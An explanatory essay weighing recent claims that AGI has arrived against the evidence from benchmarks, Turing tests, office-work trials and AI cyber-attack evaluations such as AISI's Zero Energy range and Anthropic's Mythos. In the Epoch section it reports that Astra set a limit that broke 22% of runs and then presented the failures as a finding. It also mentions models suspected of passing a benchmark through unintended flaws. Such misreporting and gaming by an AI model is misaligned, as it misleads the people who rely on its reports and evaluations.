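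Blind search and leaked solutions are both unlikely explanations for Astra's result. Blind search would take far more actions than a person needs, and the games were private, though testing a model through its developer's servers carries a small risk of a leak. ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played and found that it kept notes on the objects, rules and planned moves in a compact shorthand it had made up, as one would expect from a player that had worked out the rules.

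Narrow training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. OpenAI had five months in which to generate games like the public ones, and we can't tell from a score whether it did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a little surprising if its general ability had jumped. But that index mostly tests what a model already knows and can do, so a fast learner might not score higher on it. A good test would be an unfamiliar interactive task that looks nothing like a grid of colored cells.

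When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI." It adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. But a critic could cite its earlier statements in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*: "AGI is here when a system can ..." and "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By the benchmark's measure, Astra now learns these games more efficiently than the human baseline.

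The foundation's position is mostly consistent, although it looks like moving the goalposts. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Under that definition, failing to learn simple games shows that a system isn't an AGI, but learning them only removes that objection. The foundation would now need other evidence to keep saying that AGI has not arrived, and it says only that it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI.

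### The model or the system

Astra's best score was 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% with the standard harness, a 37-point gap that makes it unclear how much credit the model deserves for the higher score. TNW argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, not the model OpenAI sells. Even with its reasoning turned off, Astra did better with the adapter than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had tested with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

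ARC Prize uses a standard harness so that every company's model is tested under the same conditions, and because it thinks a real AGI should be able to manage under them. The foundation had also seen how much human insight a harness can contain. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had designed for ARC-AGI-3. On another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness. The researchers had evidently supplied something the model lacked, but it helped only with some games.

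OpenAI made the opposite case in July, before Astra's release. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, while human testers could remember their earlier thinking. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match the ones it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

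OpenAI has the better argument about this adapter. A language model can't play a game without some harness, so no score belongs to the model alone, and the standard harness is also a choice about what the model may remember. The adapter uses features available to any developer and contains no hints about the games, unlike a harness designed for them. One practical test of whether a harness is general would be to finalize it beforehand and use it unchanged on many unrelated tasks. If it helps with all of them, it is reasonable to count it as part of the system, as long as the claim names the system and not just "Astra."

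ARC Prize's third setup, which let Astra write and run its own programs, is harder to judge. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no computer to program. But no person gave Astra those programs, and writing them is a large part of what a clever human player with a laptop would do. To measure how much a computer helps, ARC Prize would have to give one to the human testers too.

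## The argument that AGI is already here

A single score can't prove general ability, but people usually judge one another by what they say and do. In February 2026, seven months before Brockman and Huang made their claims, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, that this method shows AGI has already arrived. All four work at the University of California San Diego, two in philosophy, one in machine learning and one in linguistics. They knew they were in a minority, and they cite a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

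### Four premises

Their argument comes down to this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. We attribute it to them because of how they behave.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current large language models show enough breadth and depth to meet that standard.

They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too."

Judging intelligence from behavior is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. If a new colleague gets your jokes, fixes a spreadsheet and finds a cheaper way to ship a parcel, you conclude that she is intelligent without examining her brain, because nothing else would explain all of this so well. Chen and colleagues say that no one test is definitive, "but evidence accumulates."

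The researchers sort the evidence about machines into three levels. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, describes the lowest as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle level requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The researchers think leading models have reached the lower two levels, and that the top one is not needed for AGI because hardly any human reaches it.

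Much of the article removes requirements that people would fail too. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a single year. (By Chollet's definition, the slower player would be less intelligent.)

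### The Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed

The best-known evidence for the lowest level is an experiment by two other researchers at the same university. Before it, Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had people talk for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but took actual humans for humans 67% of the time. (This is Benjamin Bergen, whereas Leon Bergen co-wrote the *Nature* article.)

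The new experiment, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), used Turing's original format, which is probably harder for the machine. An interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes says which is the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 games that counted. A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a human would be picked as the person in about half of its games.

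| System | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to act like a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, keeps most answers under five words and doesn't know much about the world. ELIZA is a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which the researchers included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Some interrogators thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

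The 73% result held up in two separate groups of people, but it can't be a measure of intelligence. If it were, GPT-4.5 would be more intelligent than the students it beat, and it would have lost half its intelligence when the experimenters removed the instructions about slang. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, so the model did well partly by giving answers that showed less knowledge than it had.

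Jones and Bergen say the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly measure intelligence. They also argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But the real person had no coaching on what interrogators expect a person to be like, which weakens this argument. Still, GPT-4.5 had to respond sensibly to whatever a stranger typed, and ELIZA mostly couldn't. The result is decent evidence that GPT-4.5 can converse adequately, but it shows very little about the level above.

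### Starting from humans

Chen and colleagues simply assume that humans have general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks this is the important step. Chen and colleagues believe Turing would have made the same assumption, but Easwaran isn't sure. Although Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, his 1950 paper uses the word "intelligence" only once outside its title.

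LeCun denies that humans are generally intelligent. The conclusion in *Nature* would still hold if he were right, because the word "insofar" makes it conditional on humans having general intelligence. But it would then mean only that models are no less generally intelligent than people, which would not amount to the arrival of AGI.

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects instead that the question itself is a bad one. It criticizes the article for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI," a term that many people use for superintelligence and that makes readers think of science-fiction robots. It also says that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities," so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

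The complaint about the slip seems minor, since Chen and colleagues say clearly that they don't mean superintelligence. The complaint about the grab bag is more serious. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the common picture in which all intelligences lie on one line, with human intelligence as a point on it. Chen and colleagues allow for some variety, saying that a child and Einstein both have general intelligence, with different profiles. But human profiles resemble one another much more than they resemble a model's. In early 2026, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its parts. They drew it well but attached the labels more or less at random, putting "ear" on a foot, for example. No person has that combination of abilities, and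 it isn't obvious what "human-level" means for a system that does.

### From behavior to a mind

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, accepts that we judge intelligence from behavior by inference to the best explanation, but objects that such an inference has to use everything we know, including what produced the behavior. When we see a human solve a problem, we know that she has a brain like ours, and we hope that she isn't looking up the answer on a phone. We don't know anything comparable about a machine. He compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make things that look like apples.

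Maudlin seems right that it is not prejudice to ask for more evidence from models than from people. We need to see very little behavior to credit a human with general intelligence. We would assume, for example, that a stranger asleep on a train could learn a card game. Chen and colleagues point out that we credit people "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than we already have for models, and they take this to show a double standard. But we would expect this difference if we judge people mostly from background knowledge about humans.

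"The same standard" can mean that we should be equally confident before we accept the claim, or that the same amount of behavior should be enough. Only the first is fair. Suppose, for example, that you are 99% sure an unfamiliar adult has general intelligence before she says a word, but give a new machine only a 10% chance. Your odds are 99 to 1 for the adult and 1 to 9 for the machine. To become equally sure about the machine, you need behavior that is 891 times as likely from a generally intelligent system as from one that isn't. Passing three independent tests that each multiply the odds by ten would be enough.

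Maudlin wouldn't accept this. Asked whether any performance could be good enough to count on its own, he answered, "No, of course not," and cited the machine that looks up every reply. That example shows that behavior never *guarantees* intelligence, but behavior could still make intelligence very probable, particularly since nobody could build the machine. He replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be small enough to build, but this assumes the point in dispute, that language models are unintelligent.

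The fruit comparison contains a better argument. Developers train language models to imitate human text, so we'd expect humanlike conversation from them whether or not they are intelligent. Passing a Turing test is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. This objection matters much less for tasks where there is nothing to imitate. A wax apple can fool someone who looks at it but not someone who bites it, and a model that proves a theorem nobody had proved before has passed a test more like the bite.

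*Nature* published letters in reply to the article. In one of them, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes that we judge by their outputs. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so we have no explanation of human behavior that competes with intelligence. He says we do have a competing explanation for a language model's behavior, which is the statistical prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). To establish AGI, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for what the system does.

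No machine could meet that condition, because everything a computer does is the result of its mechanism, and this would include a computer that everybody agreed was an AGI. By the same reasoning, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. "It predicts the next token" also explains less than it seems to. *Against LLM reductionism* notes that models gained abilities their predecessors entirely lacked while keeping essentially the same architecture and training process. A description that fits both the old models and the new ones can't explain why only the new ones succeed. Leon Bergen admitted to Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful." Vannacci later answered on his own blog, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle. That's true, but an explanation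 that exists only in principle can't yet compete with other explanations.

Gary Marcus and two colleagues, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, sent *Nature* another reply, and Marcus later posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In it, they argue that different processes can produce the same behavior. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could then do so with new photographs, yet nobody credits them with flexible reasoning. In a more recent study, models and people rated the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to hold back while models stayed confident.

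These examples show why one kind of behavior isn't enough. But the evidence that the models were judging differently came from how confident they were, which is more behavior. And we think little of the pigeon's reasoning largely because of everything else that pigeons fail to do. The examples support testing a system in many different ways, which Chen and colleagues also want.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes judging people and machines by a single criterion that depends on how the work gets done, not on outputs alone. Under this criterion, it matters whether a system really makes failed attempts and uses them to improve its answer, or produces one answer and presents it as the result of a search. Researchers can also look inside a machine. Chen and colleagues write of other people that "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads," but not looking inside a machine is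 a choice, and an odd one if the evidence there could settle some of the argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes evidence of how a model behaves, evidence of what information it encodes, and evidence that it actually uses that information. Researchers get the third kind by interfering with the model's workings and watching what changes. It is the strongest of the three, but it is scarce, and mostly missing for models that act as agents.

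### Breadth, depth and real work

Whether current models show enough breadth and depth depends on the standard, and the article uses more than one. It starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." Its later test is whether models have the "core cognitive abilities" at levels comparable to humans. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out the shift on Daily Nous. He says a disembodied alien might be intelligent but couldn't do the human tasks that involve moving a body, so it would not be an AGI by the opening definition. The "core abilities" standard is much easier to meet than "almost all tasks," and evidence since February affects the two very differently.

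Mathematics provides the best new evidence of depth. Recent results no longer fit the reasons Quattrociocchi and colleagues gave for dismissing earlier AI proofs, which were that some of the problems were obscure and the proofs mostly recombined known techniques. OpenAI reported in September that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By November an OpenAI system had proved a result on the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics behind particle physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the company had not released the 1,147-page written proof. A result like this belongs at the top level of evidence, which Chen and colleagues thought unnecessary. It also counts against the idea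 that models only repeat their training data. It is not evidence of breadth, however, since a machine could be a great mathematician and useless at everything else.

The most informative evidence of breadth comes from ordinary work. In October, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the same list of requirements it would use for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit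 so low that 22% of runs couldn't return any answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

Hong (2026) reached the same verdict on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Hong graded the work of six models by hand in November. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

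This is strong evidence against "almost all cognitive tasks," especially since these models are newer than the ones Chen and colleagues had in mind. But "no task passed" makes the models look a bit worse than they are. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch's standard is also that of a specialist employer. Most well-educated adults would fail to plan a research project on their first day at Epoch, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. To test the claim in *Nature*, Epoch would need to give the same files and instructions to capable people from other professions. They might well do worse than Fable 5.2 on the first day. After three months of practice they would probably do much better, but it's less clear how much a model would improve from three months in the office.

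The Remote Labor Index has the same ambiguity. It measures how often an AI agent completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the best agent at 15.8%, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out. That is very low for a company that wants to replace its freelancers. But the projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and probably few people could do 15.8% of them to a professional standard. Models may be best at breadth across fields. They have more trouble with long projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes tasks built from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The best model met every requirement only 3% of the time.

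Ethan Mollick takes a middle position, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI," as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That describes the evidence fairly well. The case in *Nature* looks reasonably good if AGI means having most of the core abilities of an individual person, though memory and learning on the job remain doubtful. The case fails for now if AGI means being able to do almost everything people do with their minds.

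### Moving the goalposts

Chen and colleagues criticize skeptics who change the test whenever a machine passes it, calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism." The title of a 2024 blog post, *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do*, sums up the complaint. Its author has heard many people say that their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT, and supposes that they would have to drop some of the usual requirements for intelligence to defend this.

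The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that it makes no sense in science to fix a single benchmark for an empirical question once and for all. As researchers learn more, they need more sensitive instruments. Jones and Bergen, for example, replaced their two-person test with a harder three-person one, which GPT-4.5 passed.

A skeptic who drops a test after a machine passes it is making a correction, not a retreat, if they have learned something else about the test. People once thought that playing chess well took general intelligence. Then programs beat the world's best players by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and the same programs could do nothing else. This showed that chess could be played well without general intelligence, so it was right to stop using it as a test. Critics of the Turing test have an even better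 defense, because they were already saying in 1964, six decades before GPT-4.5, that human judges are too easy to fool.

Without a reason of that kind, a skeptic should become less confident when a system passes his test. Suppose he thought that a system without general intelligence had a 10% chance of passing, and a system with it had a 90% chance. If the system passes, his odds that it has general intelligence should go up ninefold. He can propose another test, but he has to start from the new odds. A commenter on Leiter Reports with a doctorate in AI wrote in February that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any, because he thought proofs required going beyond the data, which these models couldn't do. He may still have good reasons to be skeptical, but the mathematics of 2026 should at least make him less confident.

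Supporters can move the goalposts too, by loosening the definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of this, saying that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments and that recent definitions have weakened it to broad success on benchmarks. The original meaning is less clear than that, since Gubrud and Goertzel used the term differently. But Chen and colleagues do move from "almost all cognitive tasks" to "core cognitive abilities" within one article, which makes their conclusion easier to reach. The same rule should apply to supporters. Chen and colleagues' reason for the change is that no individual human can do everything. That is a good reason not to require every task, but "almost all" had already allowed for some failures.

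### Is the difficulty of testing evidence?

In a very short paper, *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, Mark Pesce (2026) of the University of Sydney argues that the trouble with all these tests is itself proof that AGI is here. He says psychologists have struggled for 150 years to measure human intelligence. It is hard to divide into parts, tests stop being informative, and the criteria keep changing. AI testers now have the same problems, and he concludes that this is because they, too, are trying to measure general intelligence.

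Testing has certainly become harder. The headline claim of the latest update from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is that abilities that matter for AI research are both improving fast and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But an instrument that fails can sometimes still tell us something, just as a thermometer whose mercury has reached the top still shows that it's hot, even though we can no longer read the temperature.

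A benchmark on which every leading model scores 99% shows that the models are very good at whatever it measures, but not that the ability is general. The best chess programs are too strong for people to measure by playing against them, yet they can still only play chess. Being hard to divide into parts and measure isn't evidence of intelligence either, since the same is true of poverty and happiness.

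The reasons for the difficulty also seem to be different. IQ tests remain usable for years because people in general change slowly, while AI benchmarks become outdated within months because developers keep releasing better models, and sometimes because they train on similar questions or the answers leak. Systems that improved quickly and unevenly would cause these problems whether or not they were AGI, so the difficulty of testing is little evidence either way. Testing has also worked in some cases. Epoch's graders easily saw that a chart was cluttered, or that an experiment had gone wrong because of its own settings.

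## Why security claims are easier to check

Testing works especially well in computer security because a single demonstration can settle a dispute. If someone says that a program lets strangers read its users' files, a skeptic can ask to see it happen. No single demonstration can show that a system has general intelligence.

### A cheap check for an expensive feat

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding the factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the answer in a few minutes, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found it.

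His claim was easy to check for four reasons. The target was a single fixed number. The success condition was clear in advance, since the product had to equal 2⁶⁷ − 1. Other people could reproduce the result, and checking it took far less work than finding the factors.

A working exploit meets the same conditions. The target is one version of one program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model succeeds by obtaining a secret string that it could reach only by running its own code on the target. Other people can then run the exploit on their own copies of the program, usually in seconds or minutes, even if finding it took weeks.

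Confirming that a program crashed is easier than establishing why, because it can crash for a different reason than the one claimed. Another benchmark, CyberGym, therefore counts a crash only if the same attack does not crash a version in which the developers have fixed the flaw. Even so, Epoch AI suspects that some models pass by using a flaw other than the one the task describes, because the instructions don't clearly forbid it.

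A mathematical proof written for Lean also meets the four conditions. Lean is a programming language in which people state theorems and write proofs. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Readers who trust the kernel and the axioms can accept the conclusion of a thousand-page proof without following it. They still have to read the theorem's statement carefully, because Lean can't check whether it means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a carelessly written formula may be true only because of that definition.

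A Lean proof can settle a claim about infinitely many mathematical objects, such as "there is no largest prime." An exploit proves only that something happened once, but it happened to a real program.

| Condition | Working exploit | Lean proof | "AGI has arrived" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | One version of one program | One exact statement | An unspecified range of tasks |
| Success condition set in advance | For example, obtaining a secret string | The kernel accepts every step | None that people agree on |
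| Others can reproduce it | Yes, on their own copies | Yes, with the file | Only partly, and only with access to the system |
| Check far cheaper than the feat | Yes | Yes | For some tasks |

The last row would be a problem for AGI claims even if people agreed on a definition and a list of tasks. Epoch AI graded its office tasks by hand because someone who knew the work had to check the drafts for mistakes. Checking a research plan can take an expert nearly as long as writing one, and for some work, such as advice on raising a child, the results may not be clear for years.

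AI models will also tend to improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to check, because training a model on its own successful attempts is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Breaking into software and proving theorems are both easy to check, so success at them is a rather poor guide to how well a model will do work that only an expert can grade.

### The test on Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, published a claim that meets most of the conditions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, both models compromised the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or programs can practice attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research.

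In its earlier cyber ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's stated aim was to test whether models could discover and exploit an attack path in such a network on their own, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The claim that a model can do this is existential, so one confirmed success is enough to prove it.

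| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

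Twelve runs also provide some evidence about reliability. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a perfect record in 12 independent runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. That rate would deter few attackers, since another attempt would cost only $168.

AISI lists several conditions that narrow the claim. It switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The models had no internet access or login credentials. But a mistake in the setup gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and by AISI's account they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

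The test is strong evidence that the two models can take over a network like this one from inside, but the setup error makes it weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The error didn't make the range trivial, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

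The test meets the reproduction condition least well. Anyone can pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI launched it with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. Most people therefore have to rely on AISI's report of the result. This is better than relying on OpenAI's, because AISI doesn't sell the model and ran the test itself.

OpenAI cites abilities like these when it rates its models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by building exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, with no human help. Proving that would take tests on many systems. A model can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets,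 from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A few good examples can provide much of the proof for this, and AISI says its results support the rating.

The same model failed against other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" ones, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The labels are only a rough guide to what an AI finds difficult, since it did worse on "Medium" than on "Hard." "Astra can hack" is therefore almost as incomplete a claim as "Astra is generally intelligent." AISI's claim was checkable because it named the network.

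### Anthropic's claims for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic made a bigger claim that was harder to check. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and given it only to a handpicked group of technology and security companies. Anthropic said that in a few weeks it had used the model to identify "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities," many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the software's developers.

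Anthropic published technical details for some of these flaws. Once a developer has fixed a named flaw, outsiders can compare the old code with the new to confirm that the flaw was real. But dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of the flaws had no patch on the day of the announcement. At that point, nobody outside Anthropic and the developers it had told could count the unpatched flaws or judge how serious they were.

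Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, because publishing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers, but that doesn't make the total any better supported. An auditor can check the total without making anything public. If an auditor picked 100 of the reported flaws at random and confirmed every one, then by the rule of three, probably less than 3% of the whole list would be mistakes.

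In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped." The skeptic accepted some of the results but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that it was unclear under what conditions the model had found the flaws or what part people had played. These are fair concerns that a patch doesn't resolve, since it confirms that the flaw existed but not that a model found it without help. Marcus called the question of whether Mythos was AGI a "red herring," since AI can do harm without being AGI.

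One outside body, AISI, was able to test Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. This was a clear improvement, but AISI could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported at the time.

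In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, which Anthropic's announcement had mentioned together. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That fits the account of Anthropic's own researchers, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who call the model's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

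Some critics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early one inside Anthropic and a much stronger one that the partner companies received. GPT-5.5 was close to the early version, so some of these critics were right about that version, but Anthropic's partners weren't using it. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to distinguish between the best models.

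The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. This supports Anthropic's claim that there were many flaws to find, but it doesn't show that older models would have missed them. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and anyone who suddenly pays for that much searching will probably find more flaws.

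Two other pieces of evidence suggest that older tools were already good. The startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be much easier once somebody has found it. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they got help from Mythos. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. Curl is an extreme case, though, because it may have had very few flaws left to find.

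Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them on a fixed budget. The model seemed to raise fewer false alarms than its predecessors. Epoch AI attributes this partly to its skill with exploits, because exploiting a suspected flaw confirms that it is real, a check that critics can also use. To measure how much better Mythos is at finding flaws, someone would need to give it and an older model the same code and budget.

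### Nobody can observe that a system is secure

"This program is secure" is a universal claim, so an exploit can disprove it but no observation can prove it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that the claim also covers the future, because people who call something secure mean that certain bad things won't happen. He reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't prove the password was secure, since somebody might have guessed it the next day.

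He also argues that no observation can refute the claim that a defense is necessary. Suppose an expert says that only passwords of more than six characters are secure. To refute this, someone would have to find a shorter password that is secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. The claim that every password of more than six characters is secure, on the other hand, would be refuted by one stolen account with such a password. Experts can therefore add rules when new attacks appear, but they can't use observations to show that an old rule is unnecessary. Internet users end up with dozens of instructions about passwords and no good way to tell which ones matter.

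Evidence about security can still be useful. "Fewer than 1% of accounts with this kind of password will be broken into this year" is a testable claim that an insurer could use to set prices. Herley accepts that a time limit makes a prediction falsifiable, but he argues that people who want security want it to last beyond that limit.

A proof of security can cover infinitely many cases, but it still depends on a model of the attacker, which is a set of assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. The Diffie–Hellman method, for example, lets two people agree on a secret key while others listen in. Cryptographers have proved it secure on the assumption that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for the listeners to solve. If that assumption is wrong, a successful attack may eventually reveal the mistake. But if designers assume that attackers have an ability they lack, no observation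 will ever reveal the mistake, and everyone keeps using a defense they don't need. A proof also doesn't cover attacks outside its model, such as bribing an employee.

Many designers define security as meeting a list of goals, which lets them check whether a system meets the definition. When an attacker gets in anyway, the designers add another goal. By Herley's reasoning, this shows that meeting the list was never what they really wanted. The same is true of people who replace "AGI" with a list of tests, then add more when a system passes them all but still fails at ordinary work.

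AISI tested the models on a simulated company, so its result can't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would escape detection or do lasting damage in a company that actively defends itself. Zero Energy had automated security controls, whereas AISI had described its earlier ranges as lacking defensive tooling. But no security team was watching for intruders and responding to them. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

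Such companies are not necessarily safe, either. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling." *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, which can work even against a company with excellent software.

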